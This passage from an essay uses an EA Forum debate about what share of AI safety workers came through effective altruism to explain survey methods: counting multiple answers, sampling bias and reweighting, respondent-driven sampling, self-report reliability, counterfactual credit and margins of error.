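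An anonymous commenter on her draft said that many of those most excited about working in AI safety had come through effective altruism, and that this had long been true. In the thread, a user called calebp wrote that almost everyone he considered a "top-tier" positive contributor seemed to him to have the values of an effective altruist, though it might not be the group they identified with most. He named 13 people as examples, including Neel Nanda, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, Oliver Habryka and Yudkowsky.

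Critics answered that the result depends on which jobs one counts. The user titotal argued that the people shaping AI are mainly those building the models, and did not accept that almost all top people at AI companies share these values. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly broke with effective altruism after board members connected with it tried to dismiss him. Another user, David T, said that research institutes devoted to preventing "AI doom" would naturally be full of effective altruists, while other kinds of AI safety would not. Ben West replied to a different critic with rough figures from his own experience. The table compares the claims.

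| Jobs counted | Claimed share of effective altruists | Who claimed it, and on what basis |
|---|---|---|
| The best contributors to a good outcome | Almost all, judged by values | calebp, from people he knows |
| Institutes focused on preventing AI doom | Nearly all | David T, as what one would expect |
| The least glamorous AI safety projects | Over 80% | West, from projects he has worked on |
| Trust and safety teams at leading AI companies | Usually under 25% | West, by impression |
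| Top people at AI companies | Not "almost all" | titotal, citing Altman |
| Research on cultural bias or effects on jobs | Very low | David T, as a suspicion |

These are all impressions, and they could all be true together. calebp's is the easiest to fault. He chose his 13 examples from people who had posted or commented on the EA Forum, so all of them had some contact with effective altruism. He acknowledged that he knows many effective altruists and that some of the 13 would not call themselves that. He judged them by whether they were altruistic, ambitious and sensitive to the scale of a problem, and an engineer who had never heard of the movement could meet that test. Yudkowsky and Habryka lead institutions of the rationality community. Even if calebp is right about the 13 people's values, his list is weak evidence that effective altruism recruited them.

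Part of the disagreement arose because some readers thought calebp meant the people with the most influence over AI. He explained that he had meant those with the most positive influence, so the result depends on which work he considers positive. He had said that the ranking reflected his own "idiosyncratic worldview".

David T's more serious objection was that the high share might be partly circular. 80,000 Hours and the wider movement decide which jobs are most important, then encourage effective altruists to apply for them. Employers consider applicants' commitment to the cause, and people with a general interest in AI can earn more elsewhere without having to show that commitment. Finding that effective altruists fill these jobs then mostly shows that the encouragement worked. This explains the high share but doesn't refute it. It would still be correct to say that the organisations working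 to prevent human extinction are staffed mostly by effective altruists, as long as the claim isn't extended to everyone who makes AI safer.

West's figures show how much team size matters. Suppose a company's trust and safety team has 40 people, a quarter of them effective altruists, and a small project has five people, four of them effective altruists. The movement makes up 80 per cent of the project but only 31 per cent of the two teams combined (14 of 45 people). Trust and safety teams mostly deal with misuse of a company's products, though, so many of their members would fall outside a strict definition of the existential-risk workforce. Leaving them out would raise the combined share.

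West was answering Holly Elmore, who leads the American branch of the protest group PauseAI. Elmore had called effective altruism's work on AI safety "a talent program for Anthropic" and objected that the movement trains people who end up at the companies it ought to oppose. If she is right, the companies' alignment teams should contain many effective altruists. West's estimate doesn't contradict this, because it covers trust and safety teams rather than alignment teams.

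Eli Rose, who also replied to Koehler, thinks effective altruists still outperform others in AI safety "person-for-person", for example in founding new lines of research. He agrees that the field has grown much larger since he started funding it in 2020, when effective altruism seemed necessary just to get people to think about the danger. Rose has seen many grant applications, so his impression is worth more than most, but his applicants are not a random sample, and he did not give figures.

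Another commenter, Noah Birnbaum, suggested that employers might prefer an effective altruist to an equally able outsider because some people may join AI safety for status or future power, and a record of caring about other causes first is some evidence of better motives. Neither Birnbaum nor David T offered evidence of how often employers show this preference.

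## How to turn survey answers into a share

Suppose everyone agreed on which jobs count, and all 100 people in a small workforce answered a survey honestly. Thirty credit only effective altruism for bringing them into the field, 20 credit only the rationality community, 30 credit both and 20 credit neither. The numbers in this section are invented unless a source is named. Even with perfect data, effective altruism's share could be 30 or 60 per cent, depending on whether it includes the people who credit both.

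| Counting rule | Effective altruism | Rationality community | Neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who credits the community | 60% | 50% | 20% | 130% |
| Joint credit halved | 45% | 35% | 20% | 100% |
| Exclusive credit only | 30% | 20% | 20% | 70% |
| First contact | 35% | 40% | 25% | 100% |

The last row needs extra assumptions about where people first met the ideas. Of the 30 people who credit only effective altruism, 25 first met the ideas there, and the other five met them in a newspaper or a class. Of the 30 who credit both, 10 started with effective altruism and 20 with LessWrong. Everyone who credits only the rationality community started there, and those who credit neither started elsewhere. Under this rule, the rationality community's share is larger than effective altruism's, although it is smaller under the other three.

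The 60 per cent figure is the right measure of how much of the workforce effective altruism helped bring in. Splitting joint credit equally makes the shares add up to 100 per cent, but it assumes that the two communities mattered equally to everyone who named both. Counting only the people who credited a single community is the hardest method to defend, because if the communities grew closer and more people credited both, each one's share would fall even if each was recruiting as many people as before.

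Surveys in this field differ in how they count people who name several influences. In 2020, Open Philanthropy usually halved the credit when influences shared it. In that year's EA Survey, Rethink Priorities counted every influence people chose, so the six most common answers add up to about 176 per cent.

### Percentages of what

When people can give several answers, a percentage of answers looks much smaller than a percentage of people. If 15 of the 217 respondents in 2020 named an organisation among their top factors, that is 7 per cent of respondents but under 2 per cent of the 867 listings. Both figures are correct, but a reader who compared one organisation's share of respondents with the share of listings for another named equally often would think the first had four times the influence.

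Survey reports sometimes change the base of their percentages without saying so. In 80,000 Hours' 2022 user survey, 59 per cent of respondents said CEA had influenced their career plans, while the figure for the EA Forum, which CEA runs, was 64 per cent. Presumably only people who had named CEA were asked about its programmes. If so, the forum influenced about 38 per cent of all respondents (64 per cent of 59 per cent). The other possible explanation is that some respondents didn't know CEA ran the forum.

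Who counts as part of the workforce matters at least as much. Suppose we add 50 machine learning academics to the 100 people in the first example, and five of the academics credit effective altruism. Its share falls from 60 to 43 per cent (65 of 150), even though five more people credit it.

### What invitation through a network does

In practice, no survey gets answers from the whole workforce. In a workforce of 1,000, for example, 400 people might belong to a particular funder's network. If the funder asks its advisers for names, it might invite 40 per cent of these insiders but only 5 per cent of the 600 outsiders. If everyone invited answers, the sample has 160 insiders and 30 outsiders, so insiders make up 84 per cent of the sample but only 40 per cent of the workforce.

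Suppose that 80 per cent of insiders credit effective altruism and 20 per cent of outsiders do. Across the whole workforce, 440 people credit it, or 44 per cent. In the sample, 128 insiders and six outsiders do, or 71 per cent. The survey therefore overstates the share by 27 percentage points, even though nobody lied or refused to answer.

*Evaluating Survey Quality in Today's Complex Environment* (Baker, Brick and colleagues, 2016), a report for the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), gives a rule of thumb for errors like this. The bias is roughly the proportion of people who are missing, multiplied by the difference between those who took part and those who didn't. Here 81 per cent of the workforce is missing, and about 38 per cent of the missing people credit effective altruism, against 71 per cent of the sample. The difference is 33 points, and multiplying it by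 0.81 gives a bias of about 27 points. If both groups credited effective altruism equally often, the funder's choice of whom to invite wouldn't bias the result.

### Reweighting, and why it needs the invitation rates

The usual remedy is to weight each respondent by the inverse of their chance of being in the sample. An insider had a 40 per cent chance, so each one stands for 2.5 people, and an outsider, with a 5 per cent chance, stands for 20. The 160 insiders then represent 400 people and the 30 outsiders represent 600, so insiders make up the correct 40 per cent of the total. The share who credit effective altruism is also correct, at 44 per cent.

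This calculation works only because the example gives the invitation rates. Their ratio would be enough, since doubling both rates would leave the percentages unchanged. The table shows the results for the same 190 answers if a statistician has to guess the ratio.

| Guess at how much likelier insiders were to get an invitation | Insiders' share of the workforce | Share who credit effective altruism |
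|---|---|---|
| Equally likely | 84% | 71% |
| 4 times | 57% | 54% |
| 8 times (true in this example) | 40% | 44% |
| 20 times | 21% | 33% |

Nobody has published such rates for either of Open Philanthropy's surveys. Open Philanthropy could estimate the rates, because it knows whom it invited. It could take the staff lists of a few dozen employers, including university laboratories and company safety teams, and calculate what proportion of each kind of employee received an invitation. The weights it used in 2020 can't replace these rates, because they reflect how valuable it thought each person's career was. Weighted results from that survey therefore describe the workforce no better than unweighted ones, and may describe it worse.

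Even when the rates are correct, reweighting assumes that the outsiders in the sample resemble those who aren't in it. An adviser is more likely to know an outsider who has been to a conference or two, so perhaps 12 of the 30 outsiders in the sample credit effective altruism, when a representative 30 would include only six. Each still counts for 20 people, so the estimate rises from 44 to 56 per cent.

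The other problem is people who had no chance of being sampled. OPRE (2024), a research office in the American government, makes this point about online panels, which can't include anyone without internet access. No weight can account for someone whose chance was zero. Suppose 200 of the 600 outsiders are engineers whom no adviser has met. The 30 outsiders in the sample then came from the other 400, a rate of 7.5 per cent. A statistician who knew that rate exactly would still conclude that there were only 400 outsiders and that insiders made up half the workforce. Open Philanthropy wanted respondents who wouldn't find detailed questions about effective altruism odd, which probably excluded many people in this way.

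Weighting also makes the estimate less precise, as Baker and colleagues warn. In the example, one outsider changing her answer moves the result by two points. By a standard formula, the 190 unequally weighted answers are about as precise as 77 equally weighted ones would be.

### Methods for groups without a list

Researchers who study hidden populations, such as people who sell sex, have the same difficulty and sometimes use respondent-driven sampling. They begin with a few participants, called seeds, and give each up to three coupons to pass on to others in the group. They also ask how many people in the group each participant knows. Someone who knows 40 people is about eight times as likely to receive a coupon as someone who knows five, so her answers count an eighth as much.

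The mathematics of respondent-driven sampling depends on conditions that real groups rarely meet. *The Sensitivity of Respondent-driven Sampling Method* (2010) lists several, including that a chain of acquaintances connects everyone in the group, that participants know how many contacts they have, and that each recruits exactly one other person. But participants usually receive coupons for up to three recruits, and *New estimates for network sampling* (2020) argues more broadly that the usual adjustments assume a different design from the one researchers use.

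The AI safety workforce would be difficult to survey with respondent-driven sampling. Former MATS fellows know many other former fellows, while an engineer who moved into product safety at a large company may know only her immediate colleagues. A referral chain that started with the fellows might never reach her. *Respondent-driven sampling bias induced by clustering and community structure in social networks* (2015) examines this kind of problem.

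Rethink Priorities considered the method for the EA Survey but concluded in its *Methodology* that it wasn't feasible with the data available and might have skewed the sample further towards certain groups. Ordinary reweighting wasn't possible either, because nobody knows how likely each kind of effective altruist is to respond. Informal polls suggested that between 30 and 50 per cent of people in some heavily engaged audiences had taken the survey, and 19 per cent of Giving What We Can's members appeared in the 2018 edition. These figures are the closest thing to published response rates, but they describe the effective altruism movement rather than the existential-risk workforce.

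Rethink Priorities checks how much an answer varies with the link people used to reach the survey. Its *Demographics* reports that in 2020 about half the respondents ranked a long-term cause at least as highly as any other. The figure was between 45 and 57 per cent for people from every major link except Giving What We Can's, where it was 25 per cent. Under-representing LessWrong readers would therefore hardly affect this result, since 46 per cent of those who came through its link or a related one gave the same answer. The proportion of men varies more by link, from 59 to 84 per cent. This check is worth doing, but it can only vary the weight given to people who answered, so it cannot account for those who didn't.

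### Success stories and late arrivals

Open Philanthropy's surveys leave out most people who lost interest in the field. This doesn't affect estimates of who makes up today's workforce, because those people are no longer in it. But the funder also decided what counted as promising, so the surveys miss some people who are still in the field, such as a safety engineer whose work its advisers thought unimportant.

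The delay before advisers notice newcomers matters more in a fast-growing field. Suppose that 60 per cent of the 400 people in McAleese's count for 2022 had come through effective altruism, but only 30 per cent of the 700 who joined between then and 2025. The true share in 2025 would be 450 out of 1,100, or 41 per cent, but a survey that year which reached only people who had arrived by 2022 would still give 60 per cent. Survey organisers could reduce this error by publishing results by year of entry, so that readers could see whether the share was already falling among the latest arrivals.

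### What people remember and whom they thank

All of this relies on people's own accounts of what influenced them. There is some hard evidence on whether people know this, though it comes from job training. Smith, Whalley and Wilcox (2021), in *Are Participants Good Evaluators?*, used three American experiments on employment programmes in which participants were also asked whether the programme had helped them. Because assignment was random, the economists could estimate how much the programmes helped different kinds of participant and compare that with what the participants said.

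Two of the three experiments showed essentially no relationship. The third, on a Connecticut programme called Jobs First, showed a modest one, mainly among older participants, which Smith and colleagues think may be due to a better-worded question. In an earlier paper on one of the other two, *Are Program Participants Good Evaluators?*, Smith, Whalley and Wilcox (2020) found that people gave better ratings when they had received more intensive help, were doing well afterwards, or had seen their situation improve since they started. They seemed to be reasoning sensibly from what they could see, but they could not see how they would have done without the programme.

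If people in AI safety reason in the same way, surveys will overstate the effect of programmes and understate that of slow influences. A three-month fellowship that ends in a job offer is intensive and brings an obvious change, so a fellow will probably credit it even if she would have got the job anyway. Someone who read LessWrong for six years has no clear before and after to compare. This argument extrapolates from a very different group of people, and researchers may be better at judging such things than the average trainee, but I know of no test that shows they are.

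Rose considered the view that people overrate minor influences and that only reports of the largest ones can be trusted, though he wasn't sure he agreed. The job-training results suggest that reports of large influences can be unreliable too, since intensive help got better ratings whether or not it had worked.

Respondents' feelings about a group or movement also affect their answers. Someone grateful to a university group may name it out of loyalty, and someone who has since fallen out with effective altruism may credit their own reading instead.

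### Credit and what would have happened anyway

The largest gap is between the influences people credit and those that made the difference. When Open Philanthropy asked respondents to list their influences in 2020, it told them not to worry about whether something else would have had the same effect. It asked about that separately, but none of the four published measures subtracts people who would have entered the field anyway.

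Suppose a physics student becomes worried about AI by reading LessWrong but doesn't know how to work on it until an adviser at 80,000 Hours points her to a fellowship. She would have ignored the advice if she hadn't read LessWrong, and she would have stayed in physics without the advice. Her career depended on each influence, so each deserves 100 per cent of the credit for it, and the total is 200 per cent.

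Shares can add up to more than 100% without contradiction, and epidemiologists are used to this. In *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, Rothman and Greenland (2005) describe how a disease can come about through several mechanisms, each with several components that are all necessary for it to work. Removing any one component stops that mechanism, so the same case can be attributed to more than one cause.

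The total can also be less than 100. A second student might come across both LessWrong and 80,000 Hours when either would have been enough to bring her in. If one of them were removed, the other would still have brought her in, so each gets zero, though she would reasonably thank both.

A survey can't tell these two students apart, because both say that both influences mattered. In the workforce of 100, this is what decides how many people would be missing if effective altruism had never existed:

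- If the 30 who credit both communities needed both, and the 30 who credit only effective altruism needed it, then 60 would be missing.
- If either community would have been enough for those who credit both, 30 would be missing.
- If, in addition, half of those who credit only effective altruism would have found another way in, 15 would be missing.

The answers are identical in all three cases. Halving joint credit gives 45, which isn't the right number in any of them.

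### The margin of error

Suppose 10 per cent of Open Philanthropy's 217 respondents named a particular organisation. The standard margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9 / 217), or about 4 percentage points, which gives a range of 6 to 14 per cent. If someone repeatedly drew 217 people at random from a large workforce and calculated the range each time, about 95 per cent of the ranges would contain the true share.

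The calculation assumes a random sample, but these 217 people weren't drawn at random. Baker and colleagues say there is no widely accepted measure of sampling error for samples of this kind. Langer (2026), a pollster, quotes their association's view that reporting a margin of sampling error is "misleading" when respondents choose to take part, as they do in the EA Survey. Open Philanthropy's advisers chose the respondents to its survey, but not at random.

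Another approach is to consider the answers that the missing people could have given. Dominitz and Manski (2024) do this for election polls in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*. A *New York Times* poll in the summer of 2024 reported a margin of error of 2.8 points, but only about 1.4 per cent of the voters it tried to reach had answered. With no assumptions about the rest, their formula gives a margin of about 49 points, so the poll alone provides almost no information. That margin is far too wide for elections, since pollsters know a good deal about how people vote, but Dominitz and Manski argue that any narrower range depends on assumptions, which the pollster should state.

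If the 217 respondents belonged to a workforce of 1,000, the true share could be anywhere between 2 and 80 per cent, because about 22 of them named the organisation and the other 783 people might all have named it or none of them might. The range narrows to between 2 and 10 per cent on the plausible assumption that people outside the survey were no likelier to name an effective altruist organisation than people in it. For an influence from outside the communities, such as a doctoral supervisor, the plausible assumption would be that people outside the survey were at least as likely to name it. If 10 per cent of respondents named such an influence, 10 per cent would then be the minimum.

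A bigger survey would have a smaller margin of error but the same bias if the funder chose people in the same way. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) quotes the statistician Xiao-Li Meng on this problem: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves." At 350 respondents, about the size of the 2023 survey, the standard margin for a 10 per cent answer would shrink from 4 points to 3.

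Meng also worked out how to express bias as a loss of sample size. The invented survey of 190 people missed the true share by 27 points, and a random sample of three or four people would typically be about as accurate. According to *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026), bias cut the effective sample size of one poll for the 2024 American election by more than 99 per cent in the biggest states. That could be calculated because the actual votes were known. As *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) explains, the bias can't be estimated from the sample alone. For the existential-risk workforce, there is no election result to compare a survey with.

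### A checklist for any such figure

Baker and colleagues suggest 17 questions for judging a survey. The shorter list below is for judging claims that a certain percentage of the field came through effective altruism or the rationality community.

1. Who makes up the 100 per cent? All AI safety staff, people at nonprofits and people known to one funder are different groups.
2. Is it a percentage of people or of answers? If the shares add up to more than 100, people could give several answers.
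3. What did the question ask about: first contact, the most important influence, the last programme before a job, or what people call themselves now?
4. Did respondents see a list of names before they answered?
5. How does the figure treat people who credit both communities, and where does it put shared influences such as Bostrom?
6. Could someone with no ties to either community have ended up in the sample? If not, the survey can't say how many such people there are, and weighting won't fix it.
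7. If the figure is weighted, do the weights correct for who was likely to take part, or do they measure something else?
8. When did these people enter the field, and how much has it grown since?
9. Who ran the survey, and could they see who had praised them?
10. How many people is the percentage calculated from? Four per cent of 217 is only nine people, and a margin of error doesn't help unless the sample was random.
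11. Does the writer go on to claim that these people wouldn't have come otherwise? That needs a comparison with similar people whom the community or programme didn't reach.
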